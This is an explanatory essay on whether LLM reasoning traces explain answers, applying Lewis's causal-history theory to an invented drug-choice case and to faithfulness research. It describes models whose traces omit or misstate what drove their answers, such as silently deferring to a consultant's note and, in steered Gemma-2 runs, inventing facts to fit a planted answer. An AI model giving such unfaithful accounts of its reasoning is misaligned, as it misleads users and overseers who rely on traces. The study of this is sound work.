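# Causal-history accounts of explanation and partially true reasoning traces

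## What does it mean to say that a reasoning trace explains a model's answer?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the steps a large language model writes out before it gives its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides, and answers 30 cm. A reader would naturally take those lines as an account of why the model answered 30.

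Whether a reasoning trace explains a model's answer depends partly on how models work and partly on what an explanation is. The philosopher Bradford Skow, in the encyclopedia entry *Causal explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A causal explanation is an answer that includes information about causes, such as "the ground is wet because it rained". Reasoning traces are an awkward case for theories of causal explanation because a trace can mention some causes of an answer and leave out others that mattered at least as much.

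### How a model writes a trace and an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, set out the process as a loop. Let S₀ be the user's prompt. At each cycle the model M takes in the whole sequence so far and produces one more token, which goes on the end:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here ⊕ stands for appending the new token to the sequence. The same loop generates the trace and then the answer. In practice, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to different traces and answers on different runs, which is why it makes sense to speak of the probability of an answer.

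Some models write a trace because the prompt asks for one, such as with "let's think step by step". Others write one for any input because their developers trained them to. Some training methods reward only the final answer, so they don't directly require the trace to be true, or even to make sense to a reader, as long as it helps the model reach a good answer.

In an analogy from Levy and colleagues, you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add a single word. You would probably write down intermediate results, leave out most of the mental arithmetic behind them, and perhaps use abbreviations that only you understand. Someone who later read the board would see notes you really used, but could still misunderstand your method.

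Levy and colleagues make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from the earlier ones needs the first five to reach 42, but the list of those five does not contain the rule. They find it odd to call the list an explanation of how the program got 42. The list does not describe the method, though it does show which numbers the last step used.

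When the model writes its answer, its input includes the whole prompt as well as the trace, so a sentence in the prompt can affect the answer without ever appearing in the trace. The fact that the trace comes before the answer also doesn't show that it caused the answer. As Lanham, Chen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model might have given the same answer whatever the trace contained.

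### Why people read the trace as an explanation

Much of the temptation to read a reasoning trace as an explanation comes from its form. The text is in ordinary language and full of words like "therefore", and the name "chain of thought" suggests a record of thinking. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, say that people commonly treat traces as "provenance explanations", meaning accounts of where the answer came from.

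Researchers do this too, not only lay users. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and sorted them by how heavily each relied on the trace to show how the model works. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the trace accurately describing the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. The overall figure is an estimate because a language model sorted the papers from excerpts, but the team added manual checks for the medical papers.

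How well a trace reads is a poor guide to how the model uses it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people 50 questions about traces for school-level maths problems. Each question marked one sentence in a trace and offered four earlier sentences as options. Participants had to pick the only one whose removal would have changed what the model wrote at the marked place. They were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. This suggests that a reader's sense that one step led to another is very weak evidence that it did. The study does not show that traces misreport the causes of answers, because it tested links between sentences inside the trace, not links between the trace and the final answer.

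Users of commercial products often do not see the trace at all. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the trace, meaning the tokens the model produced before its answer, from the "reasoning representation", the form in which a user sees it. A summary can omit causes that the trace includes, but the more basic problem is that the trace itself can already be missing some of the answer's causes.

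### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

The usual vocabulary for judging explanations of a model's behaviour goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which predates today's reasoning models. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that researchers kept conflating the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

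Readers can find a text helpful for understanding how a model reached its answer even if the text isn't a reliable account of that process. In a user study by Palod and colleagues, some participants saw the trace that DeepSeek R1 wrote on its way to an answer. Others saw an argument for the answer's correctness that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. The researchers asked whether the text helped participants understand how the AI had reached its answer. Responses were favourable 56.5% of the time for the traces and 83.0% of the time for the later arguments, a wide gap, though each group had only 25 people. The later arguments were rated more helpful even though they could match R1's process only by luck.

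Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should come in degrees. An explanation of a complicated process approximates it and so loses information. If a single deviation were enough to make an explanation unfaithful, every explanation would fail and the verdict would be useless. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, adopts their definition of faithfulness. It adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

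The definition leaves open how to treat omissions. A trace may be entirely accurate and still leave out something important. Completeness is the degree to which a trace covers the causes that mattered to the answer, and authors disagree on whether faithfulness requires it.

Barez and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if its steps make a difference to the answer, its conclusion depends on those steps, and it discloses "all critical causal aspects". They also ask for soundness, meaning correct reasoning, but less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately. The trace must include everything critical, though not a line of text for every internal operation, because otherwise nobody could rely on it to understand or predict what the model will do.

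Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think it is a mistake to treat an incomplete trace as an inaccurate one. A model's computation is spread over many components working at once, so putting it into sentences means compressing it and leaving some of it out. If a prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, the trace is incomplete, but it may still be accurate about the part of the process it covers.

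This dispute is partly about the word "unfaithful", since both camps could agree on every fact about a trace and still label it differently. But separating completeness from faithfulness has a practical benefit. If "unfaithful" covers both traces that misreport causes and traces that only omit some, it becomes hard even to ask what accurate but incomplete traces are useful for.

### An invented case: four drugs and a consultant's note

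In this invented example, a doctor asks a model to choose among four drugs, A, B, C and D, for a patient. The prompt gives the patient's age, an abnormal kidney result and a note that a senior consultant favours drug C. The model writes a reasoning trace and answers C.

Suppose someone runs the model many times on this prompt and on versions of it that differ in a single respect, and counts how often it answers C.

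| Version of the prompt | Probability of answer C |
|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.85 |
| Without the consultant's note | 0.10 |
| With a normal kidney result | 0.30 |
| With a different patient age | 0.84 |

One event depends counterfactually on another if, without the other, it would not have happened or would have been much less probable. By that test, the answer depends on the note, whose removal lowers the probability of C by 0.75, and on the kidney result, for which the drop is 0.55. It does not meaningfully depend on the age, since changing it lowers the probability by only 0.01. The drops are not separate contributions to the answer, because those for the note and the kidney result add up to 1.30, which is more than C's original probability of 0.85. The two act jointly, so C is no longer the probable answer if either is missing.

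Now take three runs on the original prompt. All of them end in C, but the traces differ:

- Trace 1 cites the kidney result and the consultant's note.
- Trace 2 cites only the kidney result.
- Trace 3 cites only the patient's age.

Suppose that every medical statement in the three traces is correct. The kidney result is abnormal and counts in favour of C, and C suits patients of this age. All three traces may then be reasonable arguments for prescribing C. But the "so" in "the patient is this old, so C" can mean either that the age supports choosing C or that the age led the model to choose C. Anyone who reads the trace as an explanation takes "so" in the second, causal sense, and in that sense trace 3 is false.

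In trace 2, the kidney result did help to bring about the answer, so the causal reading is true, but the trace omits the note, which made the larger difference. A trace that reports some real causes of the answer and leaves out others is a selective trace. Strictly speaking, trace 1 is selective too, because it leaves out the model's training, without which there would have been no answer. That omission is harmless, but leaving out the note matters because a doctor might well want to know that the model was largely following a colleague's opinion.

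The phrase "partially true" has two senses. It can describe a trace that gives only part of the truth but contains nothing false, as trace 2 does. It can also describe a trace that mixes true claims with false ones. A trace that cited the kidney result and the age as the reasons for C would be partially true in the second sense, because its claim about the kidney result would be right and its claim about the age wrong. David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) lists the same two defects separately: the information in an explanation may be wholly or partly false, or it may be correct but there may not be very much of it. Someone who believed trace 2 would only need to learn more, but someone who believed the mixed trace would have to give up a belief about the age.

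The two definitions of faithfulness classify trace 2 differently. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, it is unfaithful because it omits a critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava would leave open that it is faithful but incomplete. Neither classification settles whether trace 2 explains the model's answer. The trace contains nothing false, and it names a cause without which the probability of C would have been 0.30 instead of 0.85. But a doctor who reads it cannot tell that, without the note, the model would have answered C only one time in ten.

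On Lewis's view, a partially true reasoning trace does explain a model's answer, because "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". An event's causal history is the event together with everything that caused it, directly or through other causes. The objection is that this standard is too low, since a trace can meet it while omitting the most important cause.

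## What did Lewis mean by explaining an event?

Lewis begins with a car crash. The road was icy, one tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, and he met an oncoming car at a blind corner. These causes acted jointly, and the crash depended on each of them.

### The causal history of a crash

Each of those causes had causes of its own. Lewis counts these as causes of the crash too, along with their causes, and so on back. He thinks real causal histories are either infinite or "merely enormous".

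A causal history is shaped roughly like a tree, with many chains converging on one event, but the chains can also divide. The driver's recklessness, which had roots in his childhood, led to the crash through both his drinking and the bald tyre.

Between any two causes there are usually others. The blind corner and the oncoming car made the driver swerve. The swerve, the bald tyre and the ice caused a skid. The skid and the driver's drunkenness led him to brake, which made things worse. These events took about a second, yet they are only a few stages in a continuous process. A chain of causes can therefore go back centuries and still be missing links in the middle.

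Lewis also thinks there is no single right way to divide a history into causes, though some divisions are more natural than others. The baldness of the tyre, for example, consists of the baldness of its inner half and the baldness of its outer half, and drunkenness consists of many separate impairments. So nobody can say what percentage of an event's causes an explanation covers without first choosing a way to count them.

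For Lewis, an event's causal history includes the event's own parts, but not every effect of its causes. If the driver's drinking also gave him a headache that played no part in the crash, the headache is not in the crash's history.

People often speak of "the cause" of an event as if there were only one. One person might say the cause of a car crash was the bald tyre, another the driver's drunkenness, and a third the upbringing that made him reckless. Lewis doesn't think they disagree about the causal history, which includes all three. They disagree only about which part is most salient for some inquiry. One may want the part that is easiest to put right, another the part that deserves blame. Similarly, a hospital studying how far its model defers to senior staff might call the consultant's note the cause of answer C, while a kidney specialist might pick the test result, and both could accept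 the same causal history.

Some causes are so remote or so ordinary that hardly anyone would mention them. The causal history of the crash includes the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother and the availability of petrol. Lewis thinks it would be strange, but not false, to call the petrol a cause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* criticizes Lewis for saying too little about how people distinguish causes from background conditions. A smoker who develops lung cancer would not have done so without lungs, but common sense treats his lungs as a background condition and his smoking as the cause. The distinction also depends on the circumstances. Oxygen is a background condition when a house burns down, but it may be a cause when a fire breaks out in a laboratory that is meant to be oxygen-free. Lewis includes the oxygen in the causal history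 in both cases and says that people pick it out or ignore it depending on their purposes.

### What counts as a cause

Lewis also developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, which he first published in 1973. Its basic notion is causal dependence, which is counterfactual dependence between two events that both occurred. The two events must be distinct. You could not have written "Larry" without writing "Lar", but writing "Lar" did not cause you to write "Larry", because it was part of writing "Larry".

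Lewis's theory also has to exclude "backtracking", which means reasoning from an effect back to its cause. Suppose that a barometer falls and a storm follows. To work out what would have happened if the barometer had not fallen, Lewis keeps the earlier course of events as it was, including the drop in air pressure, and changes only the barometer. The storm still comes, so it does not depend on the barometer. If backtracking were allowed, we could infer that the pressure must have stayed up and that there would have been no storm, which would wrongly make the storm depend on the barometer.

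Dependence alone misses some causes. In one example, two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B sees A pull the trigger and so does not fire. If A had not fired, B would have, so the death does not depend on A's shot. But the flight of A's bullet depends on A's shot, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, since by then B has already decided not to fire. Lewis therefore defines a cause as any event linked to the effect by a chain of dependences, even if the effect does not depend directly on that event.

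Many events happen partly by chance, and for them Lewis states the dependence in terms of probabilities. Write P(e) for the chance that event e actually had, and P₋c(e) for the chance it would have had if event c had not occurred. Then e depends on c if

$$P_{-c}(e) \ll P(e),$$

where ≪ means "is very much less than". In the invented drug case, answer C meets this condition for the consultant's note and the kidney result, but not for the age. *Causal Explanation* gives no figure for how large the drop must be, which leaves room for borderline cases, but the drop for the kidney result, from 0.85 to 0.30, is not a close call. Whatever caused the consultant to write the note also belongs to the history, as does whatever damaged the patient's kidneys.

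The theory has known problems. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw broke the bottle, but no chain of dependences connects her throw to the breaking, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Lewis later revised the theory to handle such cases by asking whether changing a cause would alter when and how the effect happens, as well as whether it happens. He also kept the principle that a cause of an event's cause is a cause of the event, even where the results look odd. For example, if a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking allows him to walk on unharmed, the boulder is a cause of his walking on.

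These difficulties matter less for explanation than they might seem to, since Lewis says his account of explanation does not depend on his analysis of causation. Someone with a different theory of causation would include slightly different events in a causal history, but could still hold that explaining an event means giving information about that history.

### Kinds of explanatory information

For Lewis, to explain an event is to give someone information about its causal history. He calls any such information "explanatory information", and a person who asks why an event happened is asking for some of it. The word "explanation" can refer to the act of giving this information or to the information itself, which might be true even if nobody ever stated it. A theory can also provide explanatory information by implying it, even if nobody notices the implication.

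Lewis's thesis is about particular events, such as one crash or one answer. He extends it to kinds of events by looking for what their causal histories share. When struck matches light, for example, the causes generally include friction, small hot spots and the release of oxygen. The thesis does not cover facts that aren't events, such as mathematical truths.

The simplest way to give explanatory information is to name one cause. An explainer could instead name several causes that acted together at about the same time, or trace a chain in which each event caused the next, as with the swerve, the skid and the braking.

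Often people know less than this and can only say that the history includes an event of a certain kind. An investigator at the scene of the crash may be sure that something made the driver swerve without knowing what. Information can also concern the overall shape of a process. You might know that a system went wrong through poorly damped feedback but not know which part should have damped it. Lewis gives the example "we have lungs because they keep us alive", which he takes to mean that lungs came from whatever process generally produces life-sustaining organs. Someone can say this without a view on whether that process was evolution or creation.

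Explanatory information can even be negative. Suppose someone asks why a CIA man was there when "His Excellency" dropped dead, and is told it was a coincidence. The listener doesn't learn any cause of the man's presence, but does learn that its recent causal history contains no plot. Lewis adds that ancient plots are no doubt somewhere in the history of every current event.

His most extreme example is an old joke about empty explanations. A patient takes opium and falls asleep, and the doctor explains that opium has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to send people to sleep. Lewis thinks even this contains a little information, because it implies that something about the opium itself put the patient to sleep. That rules out a story in which opium is inert, but merchants who want to sell it as a sleeping drug secretly give a real one to any patient they see taking it. Lewis's test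 for whether a statement contains explanatory information is whether it rules out at least some hypotheses about the causal history.

Skow's encyclopedia entry makes the test precise by defining a complete hypothesis about an event as one that lists all its causes and adds that nothing else was a cause. A statement says something about the event's causes if it rules out at least one complete hypothesis. Skow compares this with partial answers to other questions. If you ask who came to a party, "some people from Massachusetts" tells you something about the guests without identifying any of them.

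In the drug case, suppose for simplicity that only the note, the kidney result and the age could have caused the answer. Each either was a cause or was not, so there are 2³ = 8 complete hypotheses. The statement "the kidney result was a cause" rules out the four in which it was not. The true hypothesis is among the remaining four, and it says that the note and the kidney result were causes and the age was not. The statement is therefore true and informative, but it leaves open whether the note had any effect. Adding that the age was not a cause would leave two hypotheses, and then adding that the note was a cause would leave only the true one.

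A true statement that ruled out just one of the eight hypotheses would also pass the test. Lewis does not claim that all explanatory information is equally valuable, or that all of it deserves to be called an explanation. He lists several ways in which explanations can be poor, and leaves open whether a very poor one is a bad explanation or no explanation at all, because he thinks people are happy to say either. So when his view implies that a selective trace explains an answer, it means that the trace provides some explanatory information, but not necessarily that it explains the answer well.

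### Why there is no unit of explanation

Lewis calls the complete true account of an event's causal history the whole explanation. Very probably, no one could ever know it, let alone convey it. Every explanation people actually give is partial, including the best ones in science, and Lewis sees nothing wrong with that. Similarly, a good answer to "Who is Bob Hawke?" need not be a definitive biography of the Australian politician.

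The leading theory of the time, Carl Hempel's covering-law model, did set a standard amount. It held that an explanation is ideally a valid argument whose premises state laws of nature and particular facts, and whose conclusion is that the event took place. Every premise must be true, and the argument must be invalid if any premise is removed. Philosophers call this a deductive-nomological argument, where "nomological" means "to do with laws".

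Lewis points out that an argument can meet these conditions without citing any causes. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills. It is a law that nobody who takes them becomes pregnant, and it follows that he does not. The argument is valid, but the pills made no difference. In Lewis's own example, a beer advertisement appears on two televisions. Given the right laws, its appearance on the first may guarantee its appearance on the second, but a broadcast caused both appearances and neither caused the other.

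Lewis also objects to the deductive-nomological model when the argument does include causes. Such an argument is complete only in the sense that the causes it includes were together sufficient for the event. He says another explanation might complete a set of seventeen causes, or a set that goes back to the nineteenth century. The argument may include a lot of information about parts of the causal history that the listener takes for granted, and nothing new about the part the listener is asking about.

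Hardly anyone ever produces such an argument. Lewis invites readers to choose an event they think they understand and try to write such an argument for it that they are confident is exactly right. Our ancestors rarely had the laws quite right, so by Hempel's standard they had few or no proper explanations, yet they knew a lot about how things were caused.

For Lewis, it is a mistake to ask whether someone has an explanation or lacks one, because explanation is "something we may have more or less of". He is replying to Hempel, who had compared a causal statement that leaves the relevant conditions and laws vague to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. The note may help you find the treasure, but until you do, you have none of it. Lewis instead compares explanation to treasure that a shipwreck has scattered across the seabed. You will never find it all, but each coin you pick up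 is yours and a clue to where others are. You can stop looking when you have as much as you want.

The philosopher Peter Railton had already moved the covering-law model much of the way towards this view. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, describes an "ideal text" for each event, a vast and possibly infinite series of linked arguments that sets out the causes, mechanisms and laws behind the event. Nobody writes such texts, but a statement contains explanatory information to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the ideal text's contents. This gives a continuum from statements with no explanatory information to the full ideal text.

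Railton places some examples on this scale. Saying that a muon, a short-lived particle, decayed "because it was unstable" is close to the bottom, though it does tell us that a collision didn't break up the particle. Saying that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium is higher. An account of a uranium atom's decay that gives the law for its probability and derives that law from quantum theory is much higher still. Railton admits that his definition also lets in trivial statements, such as that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long, but he accepts this and puts them at the very low end.

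Lewis thinks he and Railton have little left to disagree about. Both hold that each event has an enormous structure behind it, that explaining the event means giving some information about that structure, and that there is no standard amount to give. For Lewis the structure consists of events connected by causal dependence, whereas for Railton it consists of arguments. They also disagree about whether information about laws is itself explanatory. Lewis says it isn't, but he sees little point in arguing, because in practice nobody learns about causes without learning about laws.

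The disagreement over whether all explanation of events is causal is harder to set aside. In one of Railton's examples, a gardener sprays a patch of milkweed with herbicide, which lowers each plant's probability of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05. One plant survives. Railton's explanation is that the plant had been sprayed, that it then had a 0.05 chance of surviving, and that by chance it did. The spraying is part of this explanation, but by Lewis's definition the plant's survival doesn't depend on the spraying, since the plant would have been far more likely to survive without it. Railton takes such cases to suggest that explaining chance events is not just a kind of causal explanation.

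### The collapsing star and other disputed cases

Lewis's thesis implies that every explanation of a particular event is causal. One apparent counterexample, which he credits to Railton, is a star that has been collapsing and then stops. The suggested explanation is that the star could not collapse any further without violating the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum mechanics that prevents two electrons from being in the same state. According to this explanation, no pressure held the star up and nothing else caused it to stop.

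Lewis replies that this is still information about the causal history, but negative information, namely that the stopping had no causes other than those of the collapse itself. He compares it to a request for information about arctic penguins, where the best anyone can do is say that there aren't any.

Skow (2014) argues in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* that the example gets the physics wrong. A pressure does hold up such a star, because the exclusion principle forces many of the electrons into high-energy states even when the star is, by the relevant standard, cold. There are also states in which the star is more collapsed, since the electrons have infinitely many energy levels to occupy. The star stops collapsing where the outward pressure balances gravity, which is an ordinary causal explanation. So the real star doesn't threaten Lewis's thesis, but his reply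 to the example began from a false premise.

Skow then asks whether an imaginary case would be a better counterexample. Suppose it is a law that nothing leaves a certain giant sphere, and this law overrides the ordinary laws of motion at the edge. A body reaches the edge and stops, but nothing causes it to stop. Skow accepts a version of Lewis's reply, that someone who learns that the stopping had no cause, and that nothing physically possible could have prevented it, learns something about its causal history.

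Skow is less sure in his later encyclopedia entry. Suppose radioactive decay is uncaused. By Lewis's test, "this radium atom decayed because its decay was uncaused" is a true causal explanation, since it rules out every hypothesis on which the decay had a cause. But it seems more natural to conclude that the decay has no explanation. Or suppose someone breaks a window with a baseball bat. "The window broke because there are no ghosts" also passes the test, because it rules out hypotheses in which ghosts helped. A defender of Lewis can say that this sounds false only because everyone already knows there are no ghosts. Skow doubts that people are mistaking an uninformative statement for a false one. The defence also wouldn't help with radium, since people might not already know that the decay has no cause.

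*There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)*, a reply to Skow's article, raises a similar objection using the example of a falling barometer and a storm. The barometer's fall rules out hypotheses in which whatever caused the storm also made the barometer rise, so it partly explains the storm on both Skow's theory and Lewis's. But philosophers on all sides treat the barometer as a standard example of something that does not explain the storm at all.

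Lewis allows that a statement can give explanatory information in combination with what the listener already knows. To someone who understands barometers, a falling one indicates that the air pressure has dropped, and that drop helped cause the storm. Lewis could answer that the falling barometer therefore gives a little indirect information about the storm's history, and leave others to decide whether to call that an explanation. This answer may not be satisfying, because "the storm came because the barometer fell" seems false, and even a weak explanation should be true.

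The reply to Skow suggests requiring a partial causal explanation to specify some part of the causal history. If you ask what is for dinner, "there will be potatoes" specifies part of the meal, whereas "not pizza" only narrows down the possibilities. The amended theory may still be too generous, because the Big Bang is presumably part of every causal history, so mentioning it would partly explain everything. But the amendment does exclude the barometer. It also seems to exclude the missing ghosts and the CIA man's coincidence, because they only give information about what did not happen. "The kidney result led the model to answer C" passes both the original test and the amended one, because it names an event that was among the causes.

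## How can a reasoning trace give information about causes?

Lewis published his thesis decades before language models wrote reasoning traces, and nobody seems to have applied it to these traces in print, so applying it means reconstructing what his view implies. The nearest literature draws on related philosophy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites Lewis's papers on causation, and Barez and colleagues drew on the philosophy of explanation for their criteria of faithfulness.

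### The causal history of an answer

The event to be explained is one answer on one run. In the drug case, this might be the model writing "C" at the end of the run that produced trace 2. A doctor could also ask why C is the right drug, but that is a medical question, not one about an event. Or the doctor could ask why this model tends to follow consultants, but that is a question about what many causal histories have in common, and one trace gives little information about it.

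The answer's most recent causes are the model's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer from the text so far. Those activations depend on tokens in the prompt and the trace, and each trace token came from earlier activations and a random draw. Earlier causes include the doctor's typing, the consultant's opinion, the kidney test, and the training that gave the model its parameters. But some parts of the input, such as the patient's age, are not causes of the answer.

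Lewis thinks there is no single right way to divide up a causal history, so a trace can describe facts and inferences instead of activations and still give information about causes. Researchers also have to choose a division. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split a trace into "units" and estimate how much each one affects the probability of what the model writes later. With different units, they would get a different list of causes.

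### The trace as a report and as a cause

A trace can give information about this history by describing some of the causes. Read causally, trace 2 describes the kidney result as helping to produce answer C. A trace can also be one of the causes, and then anyone who reads it sees part of the history. Similarly, an investigator who finds the bald tyre sees part of a causal history, although the tyre doesn't describe anything.

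A trace can correctly report the causes of an answer without being one of them. Suppose the consultant's note and the kidney result determine the answer before the model writes anything, and also lead it to write trace 1. The trace names both causes correctly, but the model would have answered C whatever the trace contained. In *Causation* (1973), Lewis calls an event like this an epiphenomenon, "a more or less inefficacious effect of some genuine cause". A falling barometer is an epiphenomenon of the causal history of a storm. Unlike the barometer, trace 1 contains statements, and on the causal reading they are true, so it can explain the answer without having helped to produce it.

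A trace can also be a cause without being a true report. For example, the program used the Catalan numbers listed earlier, but the list does not describe the program's method. Trace 3 could be another example. Once the model has written that C suits patients of this age, that sentence is part of its input and may make C more probable. But the patient's age is not a cause if the model would have written a similar sentence for any age.

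If the model would have written the sentence only for a patient of this age, the sentence would depend on the age, and the answer would depend on the sentence. By Lewis's stepwise definition, the age would then be a cause of the answer after all. The trace's claim about the age would be true partly because the model had written it down.

The LessWrong post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports experiments on Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, which suggest that both arrangements occur. On three of four yes-or-no tasks, a simple classifier could predict the final answer from the model's activations just before the trace began, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The traces could still have affected the answers, though. The post compares the model to a good maths student who knows an answer on sight but still works through the derivation and gives the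 answer it leads to.

The next experiment therefore pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. GPT-4 classified 69 of the resulting traces, in which the model judged whether sentences about sport were plausible. In 34 of them, the model stated true facts but gave an answer that did not follow from them. For example, it wrote that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns are part of American football, then accepted a sentence in which he threw a touchdown. In another 31, it invented facts to fit the answer, such as the claim that bicycle kicks are common in basketball.

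The post takes the non-sequiturs as a sign that the planted answer bypassed the trace, and the invented facts as a sign that it worked through the trace. If so, the invented facts were false but may still have been causes of the model's final answer. These proportions don't measure how often either happens in ordinary use, because the researchers had altered the model's activations and may have affected more than its answer.

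### Does a list of considerations claim anything about causes?

On Lewis's account, a theory can explain an event by implying something about its causes. A trace can therefore explain an answer as long as its text implies something about the answer's causes, even if the model doesn't mean anything by it.

Some traces clearly give information about causes, such as "I am choosing C because the kidney result is abnormal". Many others only list considerations: the kidney result is abnormal, C is safe for such patients, the answer is C. Taken literally, these statements are about a patient and a drug, and they could all be true whatever caused the answer.

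Readers infer causes from the considerations listed in a reasoning trace by assuming that the model writes down the considerations it is using. Lewis allows for this, since he says that explanation, like other communication, relies on both literal meaning and background. Researchers often make the same assumption. For example, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were.

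The assumption can be false, however, and this matters when a trace lists everything. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test that inserts a word into a model's input and, if the word changes the model's answer, checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. A model could pass every time by repeating its whole input word for word in its explanation.

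In the drug case, such a trace would list the note, the kidney result and the age. If listing a factor implies that it was a cause, the trace is wrong about the age. If listing implies nothing about causes, the trace rules out none of the eight hypotheses about which of the three were causes. Either way, the doctor doesn't get a true account of what caused the model's output.

Siegel and colleagues deal with this by measuring a correlation. Let I be 1 if an inserted word changes the answer and 0 if it does not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it does not. The score is

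$$\mathrm{corr}(M, I),$$

which is above zero only if the model mentions influential words more often than uninfluential ones. A model that always repeats its input gets no credit. What a list tells a reader thus depends partly on what the model tends to leave out. With a model that mentions influential considerations more often than others, a bare list is some evidence about causes. Without any such tendency, it is only an argument for the answer.

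### Testing the report and testing the text

Testing whether a report is true requires changing the thing it describes. For trace 2, this means giving the model a normal kidney result and letting it write a new trace and answer. This is the same comparison that already identified the kidney result as a cause.

To test whether the text was a cause, researchers must change the text and keep the prompt the same. They can delete a sentence, insert an error, or replace the whole trace with an ellipsis, then see whether the answer changes. If they delete the sentence about the kidney result from trace 2 and the model still answers C, that does not refute the trace's report, because the model can still get the kidney result from the prompt.

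Some steps report knowledge that came from training instead of the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava test these steps by training a model to "unlearn" one of them and checking whether the answer it gives without a trace changes. A change suggests that the model was relying on what the step expresses, even if the written step had no effect on the answer.

Another approach compares the links that a trace presents between its steps with the links in the model's behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first find the smallest set of earlier steps from which each step follows, given the problem. They then measure how much those supporting steps help to predict what the model writes, and how much the other earlier steps add. If D₂ is the information from the supporting steps and D₁ is the additional information from the others, the unfaithful share is

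$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

This measure keeps the whole prompt fixed, so it doesn't detect reliance on something in the prompt that the trace never mentions. Trace 2 could get a perfect score while leaving out the consultant's note.

### Splitting the note's influence in two

The note can affect the answer directly, because the model reads it again when writing the answer, and indirectly, because it may already have changed the trace. Zaman and Srivastava separate these effects with causal mediation analysis, which combines prompts and traces from different runs.

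Let x be the prompt without the note and xₕ the prompt with it. Let c be a trace the model writes from x, and cₕ one it writes from xₕ. Finally, let p(x, c) be the probability of answer C when the model has prompt x and trace c in front of it. The direct effect comes from adding the note while keeping the old trace:

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,].$$

The indirect effect comes from keeping the note out of the prompt but using a trace the model wrote with the note in view:

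$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. Zaman and Srivastava average over many questions; for the single drug case, the average is over many sampled traces. Suppose it gives these probabilities of C:

| | Trace written without the note | Trace written with the note |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the note** | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Prompt with the note** | 0.55 | 0.85 |

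The direct effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. They add up to the note's total effect, 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75.

The separate effects of the note and the trace do not always add up to the total effect. They do in this example because changing the trace raises the probability by 0.30 whether or not the note is in the prompt. If the new trace had raised the probability more with the note present, the total would have been larger than the sum, and there would be no unique way to divide the difference between the note and the trace.

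Suppose that all the traces written with the note are like trace 2 and never mention it. The note could still have an indirect effect of 0.30 by leading the model to dwell on the kidney result and skip the case for drug A. A trace like that favours C even for a reader who has never seen the note. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in real models. Trace 2 can thus carry part of the note's influence without reporting that influence. The direct effect of 0.45 does not pass through the trace.

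### Why deletion tests miss real causes

Suppose trace 2 states the kidney result twice. Deleting either sentence leaves the other, and the model still answers C. A researcher who deleted them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered, even though deleting both would have changed the answer.

Lewis's assassins raise the same problem, since B was A's backup. A deletion test checks only whether the answer depends on a step when everything else can change in response to the deletion, so it can miss a cause that works through a chain of dependences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple counterfactual analysis of causation, so a simple counterfactual test of a trace is unlikely to do better.

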